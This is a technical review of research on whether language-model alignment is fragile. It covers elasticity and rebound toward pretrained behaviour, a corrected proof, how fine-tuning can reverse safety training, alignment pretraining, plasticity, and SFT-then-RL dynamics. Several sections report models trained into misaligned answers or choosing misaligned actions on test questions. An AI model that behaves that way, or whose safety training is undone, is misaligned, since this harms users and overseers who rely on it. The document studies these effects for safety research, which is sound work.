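Ji and colleagues argue that the excess of pretraining data over alignment data gives language models a property they call elasticity, which has two parts. Resistance is a pretrained model's tendency to keep its original distribution of outputs. Rebound is an aligned model's tendency to return to that distribution when further training works against the alignment, and to return faster the more thoroughly it was aligned.

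### Training as compression

A model that predicts text well can also compress it. With a suitable code, a token to which the model assigns probability $p$ takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, so a token with probability 0.5 takes one bit and a token with probability 0.125 takes three. The average code length is the training loss in different units, so lowering the loss also improves compression.

Ji and colleagues use this equivalence to build an idealized model of training. They arrange the responses in a dataset as a tree, and assume that a network of finite size captures only the tree's top levels and fits all its datasets at once. The probability the network learns for a response is then the average of that response's probabilities in each dataset, weighted by dataset size.

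The compression rate $\gamma_i$ is the compressed length of dataset $i$ divided by its original length. To compare datasets, the team defines a normalized rate

$$\hat\gamma_i = \log M_i - \gamma_i$$

where $M_i$ is the number of endpoints in the part of the tree that the network captures. If all the endpoints were equally likely, the code would need $\log M_i$, so the normalized rate measures how much the model saves by knowing which are common. By this formula a higher value means better compression, although Ji and colleagues describe lower values as better.

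Their theorem concerns a large dataset $D_1$ (pretraining), a small one $D_2$ (alignment) and a still smaller one $D_3$ (further training). With $k = |D_1|/|D_2|$ and $l = |D_3|/|D_2|$, it states that

$$\frac{d\hat\gamma_2}{dl} = \Theta\!\left(k\,\frac{d\hat\gamma_1}{dl}\right)$$

and that both derivatives are positive. The symbol $\Theta$ means that the two sides are proportional, up to a bounded factor. Ji and colleagues conclude that further training harms performance on both datasets, but harms it about $k$ times as much on the small one.

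Suppose a developer pretrains a model on 1 trillion tokens and aligns it on 1 million, so $k$ is a million. Someone then trains it on another 10,000 tokens, which is 1% of the alignment data but only a hundred-millionth of the pretraining data. If this changes the normalized rate on pretraining text by 0.0000001, it changes the rate on alignment data by about 0.1. Ji and colleagues compare the datasets to two springs joined end to end, where the same force pulls on both but hardly stretches the stiffer one, which represents the pretraining data.

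### What the theorem assumes

The proof assumes that the frequencies of responses follow a Pareto distribution, in which a few responses are very common, with the same parameters in every dataset. Ji and colleagues name this as the main limitation of their theory. In fact the factor $k$ does not depend on it. Let $X_i$ be the frequency of a response in dataset $i$ relative to the average response, so that its mean is 1. The normalized rate is then

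$$\hat\gamma_i = \mathbb{E}\left[X_i \log \frac{kX_1 + X_2 + lX_3}{k+1+l}\right]$$

If $D_3$ is independent of the other two datasets, as the proof also assumes, the derivative at $l = 0$ is

$$\hat\gamma_i' = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{X_i}{kX_1+X_2}\right] - \frac{1}{k+1}$$

Multiplying the first rate's derivative by $k$ and adding the second's makes everything cancel:

$$k\,\hat\gamma_1' + \hat\gamma_2' = 1 - 1 = 0$$

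So $\hat\gamma_2' = -k\,\hat\gamma_1'$ for any distribution of frequencies. The small dataset does change $k$ times as much as the large one, but in the opposite direction. The published proof gets two positive signs because its calculation for the large dataset drops a term as large as the answer.

With the signs corrected, adding unrelated data makes the fit to the large dataset slightly worse and the fit to the small one better. Unrelated data even out the mixture, which raises the probability of responses that are rare in pretraining text, and some of those are common in the alignment data. So the theorem does not show that further training undermines alignment. Data chosen to reverse a behavior would conflict with the alignment data and could well undermine alignment, but the proof assumes independence, which excludes that case.

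The assumption that the network fits all its training data at once is also unrealistic, so the case for elasticity has to rest on experiments. If the order of training made no difference, alignment data a millionth the size of the pretraining set could change the probability of any response by at most about one in a million. Real fine-tuning turns a text predictor into an assistant with far less data than pretraining used, because that data comes last. A defender could answer that conversations are rare in pretraining text, so the alignment data dominate whenever a prompt looks like a conversation, but then the relevant ratio of pretraining to alignment data is much smaller than a million.

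### Resistance and rebound

To test resistance, Ji and colleagues fine-tuned three Llama models on three datasets and saved a checkpoint after each third of the data. They collected each checkpoint's answers to new prompts, then trained earlier checkpoints on the answers of later ones (forward) and later checkpoints on the answers of earlier ones (reverse). Reverse training had the lower loss in all 27 comparisons. The table gives the losses for the first and third checkpoints, with reverse training listed first.

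| Fine-tuning data | Llama2-7B | Llama2-13B | Llama3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca (instructions) | 0.167 / 0.235 | 0.184 / 0.235 | 0.234 / 0.259 |
| TruthfulQA (factual questions) | 0.201 / 0.254 | 0.183 / 0.243 | 0.239 / 0.290 |
| BeaverTails (safe answers) | 0.285 / 0.288 | 0.246 / 0.261 | 0.228 / 0.271 |

The direction is consistent, but some of the 27 gaps are tiny, the smallest being 0.1719 against 0.1721. The loss also depends on how predictable the target answers are. If later checkpoints write more varied answers, any model would have a higher loss on them, whether or not it resisted learning. Comparing each loss with the lowest loss achievable on the same answers would separate the two explanations.

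To test for rebound, Ji and colleagues trained Gemma-2B and Llama2-7B on between 1,000 and 10,000 positive movie reviews, then on smaller numbers of negative ones. They measured how often the models continued a review in a positive tone. Models with more positive training started more positive, fell faster during training on the negative reviews, and ended lower. The decline then slowed. Ji and colleagues attribute the fast fall to rebound and the slowdown to resistance, because by then the model was close to its pretrained state.

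A simpler possible explanation for the speed of the fall is that a model trained on many positive reviews gives negative text a low probability, so negative examples produce large errors and large gradients. This would happen regardless of how much pretraining the model had, but it does not explain why the most positive models ended up lowest.

The tests of size and pretraining volume are more directly relevant to the theory. Among Qwen models with 0.5, 4 and 7 billion parameters, the larger ones fell faster at first and then leveled off more. A 72-billion-parameter model also rebounded. Checkpoints of TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, showed the same trend as pretraining volume increased, both at 2, 2.5 and 3 trillion tokens and at 0.1, 0.5 and 1 trillion. Replacing supervised fine-tuning with direct preference optimization in the reversal stage did not change the pattern.

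These trends fit elasticity, but larger models may simply learn anything faster from a few examples. The TinyLlama trend also fits progressive sensitivity, under which the same data would disturb a later checkpoint more. It fits less well with a general loss of plasticity, which should have made later checkpoints slower to pick up the negative tone. But changing the tone of a review is easy, and a model might lose the ability to learn harder tasks first.

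### Which examples pull a model back

If pretraining exerts a pull, some training examples may trigger it more than others. Bach, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection*, using two aligned models and 15,000 harmless instruction examples. They fine-tuned each model on 3,000 of the examples, choosing those with the largest gradients, those closest to the median gradient, or a random set. They then measured the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from each fine-tuned model to the pretrained model and to the aligned one. KL divergence is zero when two output distributions are identical.

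| Model | Examples | Divergence from pretrained model | Divergence from aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | largest gradients | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | random | 0.15 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | median gradients | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | largest gradients | 0.51 | 0.14 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | random | 0.55 | 0.11 |
| Llama 3.1-8B | median gradients | 0.68 | 0.06 |

Training on examples with large gradients left both models closer to their pretrained versions, and leaving those examples out preserved more of the alignment. These were mostly short-answer tasks, where the target is much shorter than a wordy assistant's usual reply. Learning to give terse answers could by itself make a model resemble its pretrained version, without any pull from the pretraining data.

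Bach and colleagues also looked for the pull in the weights. They compared each example's gradient with the direction from the aligned weights back to the pretrained ones, using only the 1,000 weights in a layer that alignment had changed most. In the final layer, larger gradients matched this direction somewhat more closely, with correlations between 0.18 and 0.41. They found no relationship in the middle layers. They call this preliminary support, which seems right for correlations of that size.

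### A model that is already full

Ji and colleagues also appeal to the limited size of a network. They compare a network in training to a region that puts its resources into a big city before its villages. In a related argument, limited capacity is the main cause. The number of parameters limits how much information a network can store, and once pretraining has filled it, the network can learn new information only by losing some of the old.

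Limited capacity differs from loss of plasticity, because a network with no spare capacity may still learn quickly, but it forgets earlier training as it does so. If limited capacity is the cause, small models should run out of room after fewer tokens than large ones. After that, no choice of learning rate or data order could remove the trade-off between old and new abilities. A larger model trained on the same text would have room for both.

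Elasticity does not predict that small models are especially fragile. The ratio $k$ depends only on the datasets, so it is the same for models of any size that are trained on the same text and aligned in the same way. In the Qwen experiments, rebound was weakest in the smallest model. If an excess of pretraining data does make small models especially fragile, it must do so because of their limited capacity.

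It is hard to tell when a model is full. If, for illustration, a network could store two bits per parameter, LFM2.5-350M would hold 700 million bits, or one for every 40,000 of the 28 trillion tokens it was trained on. It would have been full for most of its pretraining and kept improving by replacing less useful information with more useful information. Post-training could do the same. Alignment may also need little space if it mostly teaches a model when and how to use what it already knows.

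Patil and colleagues' results with loss smoothing count against a strict capacity limit in OLMo-1B. The method preserved more of the older abilities than ordinary fine-tuning did without adding parameters, so the network had room for them, though a model with 200 million parameters might not have enough.

### The argument from direction

Loss of plasticity does not explain well why alignment is easy to reverse, because a uniform loss would slow alignment and its reversal by the same factor. Suppose aligning a model takes 1,000 examples and reversing the change takes 100. If loss of plasticity halved the effect of every example, aligning would take 2,000 examples and reversing would take 200, which is still a tenth as many.

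Safety training could be easy to undo because unsafe behavior is easier to learn than safe behavior, or because models return to an earlier state more easily than they leave it. To distinguish these explanations, Ji and colleagues trained models on negative reviews first and positive ones second, and these models also rebounded toward their earlier behavior.

Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, found the same with misaligned behavior. They fine-tuned base models on bad advice until the models gave misaligned answers to unrelated questions, then trained them on good advice. Misalignment fell sharply within a few steps, however long the training on bad advice had lasted. Fine-tuning therefore moves a model more easily back toward its starting point than away from it, whether that makes the model better or worse.

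Huang and colleagues explain rebound without reference to the amount of pretraining data. Each step of supervised fine-tuning raises the probability of the target token and lowers the probabilities of the tokens the model currently favors. The second effect is their "rebound force". In the simplest case, with a single token and no interaction between tokens, it equals

$$R = -a\sum_i q_i^2 + (1-a)\sum_j r_j^2$$

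Here $a$ is the probability of an aligned answer, $q_i$ is each aligned answer's share of that probability, and $r_j$ is each unaligned answer's share of the remaining probability. Suppose $a$ is 0.9 and there are ten equally likely unaligned answers. If the model has only one aligned answer, $R$ is −0.89. If it has ten equally likely ones, $R$ is −0.08. A narrowly aligned model is thus much easier to return to unaligned answers, and in the experiments alignment to varied responses lasted longer than alignment to a single stock refusal.

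The team also found that reversal is incomplete. In one run, Gemma-2-2B gave positive reviews an average log probability of −3.000 per token before any review training. The team trained it on positive reviews, then on negative ones until its tone returned to its starting point. The average was then −2.893 after a first stage of 128 steps and −2.874 after one of 1,024. Models with a longer first stage also relearned the positive tone faster. A pull toward the pretraining distribution does not by itself explain these lasting effects. However, part of the gain in log probability may come from learning how reviews are written, which the negative reviews also taught.

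The best defense of the plasticity explanation is that an uneven loss of plasticity could produce the asymmetry. Kastner and colleagues found an imbalance between strong and weak directions in small networks, and a similar one could develop in language models. If pretraining leaves a language model able to change only along directions it has used heavily, alignment could be slow while a return to familiar behavior stays fast.

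This reply is coherent but much weaker than the original claim. A model that is slow to learn only what differs from its pretraining is hard to distinguish from one held back by its pretraining data. Telling them apart would require training several checkpoints on two equally difficult probe tasks, one close to the pretraining text and one far from it. If the loss of plasticity is selective, learning on the distant task should slow down as pretraining continues, even when there is no earlier behavior to return to.

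### Alignment data in pretraining

If only the volume of data matters, more alignment data should work better, and it should make no difference when the model sees them. Researchers have tested both predictions by moving alignment data into pretraining.

In an early test, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. In their best method, an automatic scorer labeled each sentence as good or bad, and the model learned to predict text given the label. Users then asked for text labeled good. On a measure of how much personal information the models revealed, where lower is better, the score was 0.0013 when the team applied the method throughout pretraining, 0.0018 when they applied it only to the last half of the tokens, and 0.0023 when they applied it only to the last tenth.

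More feedback gave better results, as the volume account predicts, but the models that received more feedback also received it earlier. The experiment does rule out heavy pretraining as the cause of the gap, because the models were trained on about 27 tokens per parameter, which is close to the compute-optimal ratio and far below any level at which researchers have reported overtraining effects. Late alignment can therefore work less well than early alignment even in a lightly trained model.

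In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on 550 billion tokens. About 1% of the training data was synthetic documents they had added, in which AI systems behave well in high-stakes situations. On questions offering one aligned and one misaligned action, the addition reduced the base model's rate of misaligned choices from 45% to 9%. On questions for which the team had written no documents, the rate fell from 40% to 6%.

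The advantage persisted after post-training. After identical supervised fine-tuning and preference training, and with a prompt asking for helpful, honest and harmless behavior, the model with the added documents chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, against 34% for the ordinary model. This supports the idea that pretraining leaves tendencies that post-training does not erase. It is weaker evidence that a token of pretraining data has more effect than a token of post-training data, because the synthetic documents dealt with deception and power-seeking, which the questions tested, while the safety data in post-training mostly dealt with toxicity and misuse.

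Two of the team's other results are hard to explain by the amount of data alone. Adding the good examples only in the last 10% of base-model training gave most of the benefit of adding them throughout, with less data. When Tice and colleagues added documents about misaligned AI instead, the base model got worse, from 45% to 51%, but after post-training it did better than the ordinary model. They suggest that seeing more of a bad behavior may make it easier to train a model out of it.

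*Pretraining Curricula Enable Selective Fine-tuning* (July 2026) provides similar evidence. It compares a model pretrained on a balanced mix of aligned and misaligned text with one whose share of misaligned text rose during pretraining. After fine-tuning on aligned text alone, both models behaved equally well in ordinary use. On prompts designed to elicit misaligned answers, the model trained on the balanced mix was more likely to give them, even though the other model had seen more misaligned text just before fine-tuning.

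Clean pretraining text does not guarantee that the behavior a model reverts to will be safe. *Beyond Safe Data* (2026) argues that models can combine harmless material into unsafe behavior. In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) compared base models with 1.7 billion parameters, each trained on 600 billion tokens. The model trained only on safe text was the least safe under ordinary sampling. The others were also trained on safety data, such as refusals and harmful passages rewritten with an explanation of the danger.

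Sam and colleagues introduced these safety data at the start of pretraining, after 20% or after 60%. Under ordinary sampling, the base models given the data after 20% or 60% were the safest, although they were trained on less safety data than the model given them from the start. After further fine-tuning on math problems, the model given the data after 20% retained its safety best. With a decoding method that discards continuations the model itself classifies as harmful, introducing the data from the start worked best. The best timing thus depends on how the developer will use the model, and more safety data did not reliably make the model safer.

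## Can a heavily pretrained model still learn what post-training asks?

Suppose a developer applies the same post-training to an early and a late checkpoint from one pretraining run. The three views lead to different predictions about how the two will compare.

| View | Learning of the new task | Retention of old abilities |
|---|---|---|
| Long pretraining reduces the ability to learn | smaller or slower gains, even at the best learning rate | no direct effect, but worse if the developer trains harder to compensate |
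| Long pretraining makes a model easier to damage | as good or better, unless protecting old abilities requires very small steps | worse, for a weight change of the same size |
| Pretraining data outweigh alignment data | slower where the new behavior conflicts with the pretraining text | good, but the new behavior is easily lost |

The third prediction depends on how much more data a model sees before post-training than during it, and in recent models the gap is smaller than one might expect. *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) collects figures for two open models. SmolLM3 trained on 11.2 trillion tokens before post-training and 37.5 billion unique tokens during it, a ratio of about 300 to 1. For Olmo 3, the ratio is about 135 to 1.

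### One checkpoint, two descriptions

Overtrained models have been described both as having lost plasticity and as having shifted toward it because researchers measured different things. Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues measure how much a model improves, so they count OLMo-1B's lower instruction-following scores after its longest pretraining as a loss. Rofin and colleagues measure how far fine-tuning shifts a model's internal representations and how much it lowers scores on unrelated tests, and both effects are larger in later checkpoints. They deliberately leave out how well the fine-tuned models handle new instructions, so their results don't show that late checkpoints learn better.

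Both descriptions can be true of the same model, because a later checkpoint can change more in a step and still learn less from it. For a single weight on a quadratic loss with curvature $h$, one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ moves the weight by $\eta h$ times its distance from its best value and leaves $(1-\eta h)^2$ of the excess loss. If $\eta h$ is 0.5, the weight moves halfway and the step removes 75% of the excess. If the curvature is 3.6 times higher in a later checkpoint, $\eta h$ is 1.8, so the weight moves 3.6 times as far and overshoots, and the step removes only 36%. Halving the learning rate for that checkpoint brings $\eta h$ to 0.9, and the step removes 99%.

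Large changes during fine-tuning are therefore better evidence of sensitivity than of plasticity.

### Ossification

The idea that pretraining can harden a language model dates back to at least 2021. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, trained transformers of many sizes on Python code, some from random weights and some after pretraining on English text. They measured the benefit of pretraining as $D_T$, the extra Python that a fresh model would have needed to match the pretrained one. When Python data were scarce, they found

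$$D_T = k\,D_F^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

where $D_F$ is the number of characters of Python used for fine-tuning and $N$ the number of parameters. For pretraining on text, $\alpha$ was 0.18 and $\beta$ was 0.38. In a 40-million-parameter model fine-tuned on 300,000 characters, pretraining was worth about 1,000 times that much Python. The multiplier shrinks as fine-tuning data grow. By the formula, ten times as much data cuts it by a factor of 6.6.

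Pretraining hurt the smallest models once they had enough Python to train on. With more than 100 million characters, one-million-parameter models did better when trained from scratch. Small pretrained models could not catch up even with 10 or 100 times the data that a model trained from scratch needs to come within about 1% of its best loss. The team called this ossification and compared pretraining to a bad starting point that a model struggles to recover from.

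This is early evidence for loss of plasticity in language models, and it appeared in the smallest ones, as the hypothesis predicts. But Hernandez and colleagues used settings tuned for training models from scratch on ordinary text. They tried only a few other learning rates, mostly for larger models on small datasets, and noted that more tuning might have fixed the problem.

Ossification appeared only when fine-tuning data were abundant, which was once a good reason to ignore it in post-training but is now a weaker one. SmolLM3's post-training used 37.5 billion tokens, about 12 per parameter. The same data would give a 350-million-parameter model 107 tokens per parameter, five times the compute-optimal amount for a whole pretraining run. However, much of that data is language and code the model already handles, so it is more familiar than Python was to a model trained on English.

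A later study of a 2.8-billion-parameter model, *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024), fits the loss after fine-tuning with a formula of the form

$$L = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

where $p$ is the amount of pretraining, $f$ the amount of fine-tuning data, $G$ a gap that no amount of pretraining closes, and $E$ the lowest loss possible. In this formula more pretraining always helps, though by less and less. It cannot represent ossification, so the fit is not evidence against it. The model came from the Pythia family, whose pretraining ended at around 300 billion tokens, or roughly 110 per parameter at this size. That is too few to test the effects of heavy overtraining.

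### Fine-tuning successive checkpoints

Sun and Dredze (2024), in *Amuro & Char*, compared checkpoints taken at intervals throughout OLMo-1B's pretraining. They fine-tuned each checkpoint on four tasks, with 6,000 training examples per task: writing summaries, writing questions, judging whether one sentence implies another, and detecting paraphrases. They also trained each checkpoint on a mixture of instructions.

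The test datasets fell into two groups. On some, such as HellaSwag, which tests common sense, the base model improved during pretraining and fine-tuning added nothing at any checkpoint. On others, such as MNLI, which tests whether one sentence implies another, the base model never improved, but fine-tuning helped a great deal.

In the second group, all the checkpoints started from about the same score, but later checkpoints scored higher after fine-tuning. Pretraining had therefore made them better at learning the task, and this improvement did not show up in the base model's scores. The benefit leveled off at around 424,000 steps, which is about 1.8 trillion tokens by the counts that Springer and colleagues list for the same model. The Zyphra formula predicts that learning will start to decline at that budget in a model of this size, but Sun and Dredze report only diminishing returns beyond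 it.

They also write that earlier checkpoints gained more from fine-tuning. That is hard to reconcile with a flat starting score and a rising final score. It would make sense for tasks the base model had been improving on, since later checkpoints would have less left to learn.

The results on retention offer little support for the damage view. Training on a classification task cut performance on text generation by an average of 61%, while training on generation left classification almost unchanged. This pattern held at every stage of pretraining, and the choice of task mattered far more than the checkpoint. However, the learning rates were only lightly tuned, and a higher rate might have exposed a difference between checkpoints.

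### Learning by deleting weights

A model that has become rigid might need large changes to its weights before it can learn anything new. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Deleting Weights in LLM Post-Training*, found that tiny changes can be enough. Their method, Deletion Tuning, gives no weight a new nonzero value and only chooses which weights to set to zero. It works on the gate projection, a matrix in each transformer block that controls how strongly the units of the feed-forward layer pass on their signals. During training, the model replaces each weight $W$ in that matrix with

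$$\tilde W = W\,\sigma(\alpha G)$$

where $G$ is a trainable number and $\sigma$ a function that rises smoothly from 0 to 1. The researchers increase $\alpha$ as training goes on, which turns the smooth factor into an on-off switch. In the finished model, weights with a positive $G$ keep their pretrained values and the others become zero. In the main reinforcement learning experiments, the method deleted fewer than 0.05% of all the model's weights.

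The team tested three kinds of post-training. The first was reinforcement learning with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), in which a model makes several attempts at each problem and training favors the attempts that score above the group's average. The second was supervised fine-tuning. The third was on-policy distillation, in which the model writes its own answers and learns from a slowly updated copy of itself that can see a reference solution. The table shows some of the accuracies in percent.

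| Training and test | Model | Before | Full fine-tuning | Deletion only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning, school math | Llama 1B | 1.2 | 60.5 | 54.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, school math | Llama 8B | 60.3 | 83.2 | 83.6 |
| Reinforcement learning, six math tests | Qwen 3B | 37.7 | 44.4 | 42.0 |
| Reinforcement learning, six math tests | Qwen 30B | 49.4 | 58.4 | 58.5 |
| Supervised fine-tuning, hard reasoning | Llama 1B | 2.2 | 8.4 | 5.7 |
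| Supervised fine-tuning, hard reasoning | Llama 3B | 8.9 | 11.4 | 11.4 |
| Distillation, tool use | Qwen 7B | 41.2 | 68.0 | 69.1 |

For each kind of training, deletion matched full fine-tuning in the largest model tested. Under reinforcement learning, smaller models with deletion reached 90% to 99% of the accuracy of full fine-tuning, but those scores include what the models could already do. Qwen 3B improved on its starting score only 64% as much with deletion as with full fine-tuning.

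These results make it hard to argue that heavy pretraining leaves a model unable to adapt. Llama 3-8B, pretrained on about 1,900 tokens per parameter, gained 23 points when researchers deleted a tiny fraction of its weights. But a small change can still be hard to find. The researchers had to train a separate number for every weight in the gate projections to choose which ones to delete.

The experiment also provides little evidence about how much a model can learn that is truly new, because deletion can only select among connections that pretraining has already built. Some of the gain may come from presentation, since an instruction-tuned Llama model's starting score of 1.2% suggests that it was failing to answer in the expected format. Lu and colleagues do have evidence of new abilities, as the share of problems that Llama 8B solved at least once in 128 attempts rose from 95.3% to 99.6%.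 But a model that solves a problem once in 500 attempts will fail all 128 about 77% of the time, so training may just have made rare successes common.

Above all, the team fine-tuned only finished models, so there are no earlier checkpoints to compare them with. The weaker results in small models show that deleting weights can do less when there are fewer to choose from. They aren't evidence of lost plasticity, since full fine-tuning still worked in those models.

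Throughout reinforcement learning, Deletion Tuning kept the three Llama models within one point of their starting average on six tests of older abilities. Full fine-tuning lowered that average by 1.3 to 3.1 points. Training a random 0.05% of the weights, about as many as Deletion Tuning removed, also caused more forgetting than Deletion Tuning did. A heavily pretrained model can therefore learn a skill with little damage to its older abilities, and the amount of damage depends on more than how many weights change.

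### Small models in use

Companies now routinely post-train small models after extreme amounts of pretraining. Liquid AI's figures allow a rough comparison of two generations.

| | LFM2-350M | LFM2.5-350M | LFM2.5-230M |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining tokens | 10 trillion | 28 trillion | 19 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 28,600 | 80,000 | 82,600 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 65.0 | 77.0 | 71.7 |
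| IFBench (following instructions) | 18.2 | 40.7 | 38.4 |
| CaseReportBench (extracting data) | 11.7 | 32.5 | 22.5 |
| BFCLv3 (using tools) | 23.0 | 44.1 | 43.3 |
| MMLU-Pro (knowledge) | 19.3 | 20.0 | 20.3 |

The 230-million-parameter model has a third fewer parameters than the older LFM2-350M and was trained on nearly three times as many tokens per parameter, yet it follows instructions better. However, it scored 5.3 on a simulated telecom support task, while LFM2-350M scored 10.8.

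Post-training changed between the generations too. For the older family, *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) lists supervised fine-tuning, preference training and merging several trained models. The newer models add reinforcement learning. According to Liquid AI's *LFM2.5-230M*, the smallest model also learned from the outputs of LFM2.5-350M during supervised fine-tuning. The knowledge scores hardly moved while the instruction scores jumped, so much of the improvement probably came from post-training. If so, models pretrained on about 80,000 tokens per parameter could still learn a great deal from post-training.

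They also remained trainable afterward. Liquid AI fine-tuned the 230-million-parameter model to turn spoken-style commands into sequences of actions for a humanoid robot, and describes the fine-tuning as quick. A partner company, Distil Labs, fine-tuned LFM2.5-350M to call tools in smart-home, banking and command-line tasks, and Liquid AI reports that it reached more than 95% accuracy. These are narrow tasks, and Liquid AI advises against using either model for math, code or creative writing.

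In the larger LFM2.5-1.2B family, Liquid AI likewise increased pretraining from 10 trillion to 28 trillion tokens, or about 23,300 per parameter, and scaled up reinforcement learning. *Faster Reasoning at the Edge*, a news article on the company's small reasoning model, describes forgetting as the difficulty that shaped the model's training. Small models can lose earlier skills when training moves to a new domain, so the team trained the model in phases. They also introduced step-by-step reasoning before supervised fine-tuning.

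This record is still compatible with a partial loss of plasticity, because an earlier checkpoint might have gained more from the same post-training. Liquid AI has not published that comparison.

### Reinforcement learning after long fine-tuning

At the largest companies, post-training has grown from a brief final step into a large part of training. *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training* (Lambert, 2026) reproduces an estimate that post-training and reinforcement learning grew from 5% of Anthropic's and OpenAI's combined compute in early 2024 to 55% in late 2026, while pretraining fell from 67% to 7%. A model therefore has to keep learning through many stages, and each stage could make the next less effective.

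Too much supervised fine-tuning is the clearest candidate for such an effect. *When RL Fails after SFT* compares checkpoints of a 4-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on math problems for 2 and 32 epochs (passes through the data). The longer training barely changed the share of problems solved on the first attempt, 15.8% against 15.2%. But the model's entropy fell from 0.184 to 0.024, so it almost always chose the same next token, and it benefited less from several attempts at a problem. The 32-epoch checkpoint then gained much less from reinforcement learning, both on math and on unrelated tasks.

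Other experiments support the same conclusion. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate software screens and began reinforcement learning after one to five epochs of fine-tuning. The agent fine-tuned for one epoch started with lower rewards, but it learned faster and ended with the highest reward. *Quagmires in SFT-RL Post-Training* (2025) reports that fine-tuning on repeated passes through a smaller set of examples can raise a model's score after fine-tuning but lower its score after reinforcement learning.

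The effect is not universal. *RL Is Neither a Panacea Nor a Mirage* (2025) found that performance on unfamiliar variants of a task peaked early in fine-tuning and then fell. Reinforcement learning recovered up to 99% of the lost performance in a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model and up to 85% in an 11-billion-parameter Llama model.

### Too rigid, or too few different attempts?

Under GRPO, a group of attempts that all get the same reward gives no direction for learning. Aphale and Liu (2026), in *SFT Overtraining Predicts Rank Inversion via Entropy Collapse Under RLVR*, work out how often this happens. For attempts that succeed independently with probability $p$, the chance that all $g$ attempts get the same result is

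$$p^g + (1-p)^g$$

With groups of eight, the model learns nothing from more than half of the groups when $p$ is below about 0.083. That share is 85% at $p = 0.02$ and only 3% at $p = 0.35$.

A model can have a reasonable average success rate and still provide no training signal. This happens if it solves 19% of problems every time and never solves the rest, because all its attempts at a given problem then get the same result. Low entropy pushes a model toward that state.

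Aphale and Liu fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on 5,000 coding problems for different lengths of time, then trained each checkpoint with GRPO for 400 steps. They scored the models on 40 held-out problems by pass@1, the success rate of single attempts, and pass@10, the chance of at least one success in ten attempts. The last two columns come from a separate evaluation with 128 samples per problem instead of 20. All values are averages over three runs.

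| Epochs of fine-tuning | Entropy before GRPO | Pass@1 before GRPO | Highest pass@10 during GRPO | Pass@10 before GRPO, 128 samples | Pass@10 after GRPO, 128 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.227 | 15.1% | 80.6% | 66.3% | 59.7% |
| 1.9 | 0.163 | 16.3% | 75.0% | 66.0% | 64.3% |
| 2.9 | 0.156 | 15.9% | 67.1% | 65.5% | 59.4% |
| 3.8 | 0.171 | 17.3% | 60.8% | 67.5% | 56.6% |
| 5.8 | 0.120 | 18.7% | 48.1% | 70.0% | 55.3% |

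In the scores taken during training, the checkpoint that looked best beforehand ended up worst, 32.5 points below the single-epoch checkpoint. In the evaluation with more samples, that gap is only 4.4 points, and GRPO lowers pass@10 at every depth. The effect has the same direction in both sets of scores, but its size is very uncertain.

The researchers repeated the experiment with a 6.7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model and found no harm from longer fine-tuning. That model started with a pass@1 between 35% and 41%, so only a few of its groups would have lacked a signal. This fits the exploration account, although the two models also differ in size, family and pretraining.

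A missing signal should leave a model where it was, so it can't explain why, in one run, the pass@1 of the most heavily fine-tuned Qwen checkpoint fell from 8.5% at step 50 to 2% at step 200. Aphale and Liu attribute the fall to leftover momentum in the optimizer and to weight decay, but this explanation seems weak at a learning rate of one millionth. Another possible explanation is interference. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) argues that reinforcement learning on some problems can make a model worse at others, and that training on a model's own attempts favors the problems it could already solve.

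The evidence from the 32-epoch math checkpoint is harder to classify. During reinforcement learning it had larger gradients than the 2-epoch checkpoint, but its weights moved less and its rewards rose less. The large gradients seem to favor rigidity, because they mean that some signal reached the weights, but with Adam a rare signal can produce the same pattern. If a weight gets a strong gradient in one step out of a hundred, the running average $m$ is about 1% of that gradient and $\sqrt{v}$ about 10%, so the average step is a tenth of what a steady gradient would produce.

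*When RL Fails after SFT* defines plasticity as a fine-tuned model's ability to improve from reward. By this definition, a model has lost plasticity if it can't learn or if it never produces anything worth rewarding. Nikishin and colleagues used a stricter test that separated these two cases by training a fresh network on the failing agent's stored experience.

Researchers could run a similar test on language models by using supervised learning to train both checkpoints on correct solutions from another model. If the 32-epoch checkpoint learned them as fast as the 2-epoch one, it had only lacked good attempts to learn from. If it was slower at every learning rate, its weights had become harder to train. Until someone runs such a test, lack of exploration is the better explanation for the coding results, and the math results remain ambiguous. Neither set of results is direct evidence about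 long pretraining.

### Resets during long runs

Reinforcement learning can also stall without excessive fine-tuning beforehand. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) describes prolonged reinforcement learning (ProRL), which continues training far longer than usual. Simply extending one run caused a sudden drop on a competitive programming test. In other runs, improvement stopped while the model moved sharply away from its reference model, a saved copy used to limit how far it changes.

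The anchor works through a penalty. Training maximizes

$$\text{reward} - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $\pi$ is the current model, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the reference model and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty. As the model improves and moves away from the reference, the penalty grows. Progress stops when the reward from a further change no longer outweighs the added penalty, even if the model could still learn. The developers' remedy was to make the current model the new reference, which brings the penalty back to zero, and to clear the optimizer's running averages.

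The ProRL reset leaves every weight unchanged, unlike the resets that helped game-playing agents. If training then improves the model again, the weights were still trainable, and the obstacle was the penalty, the optimizer's outdated averages or both. In Lyle and colleagues' small networks, by contrast, clearing the averages afterward would not have revived the dead units.

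## Is the cause the number of tokens or the optimizer settings?

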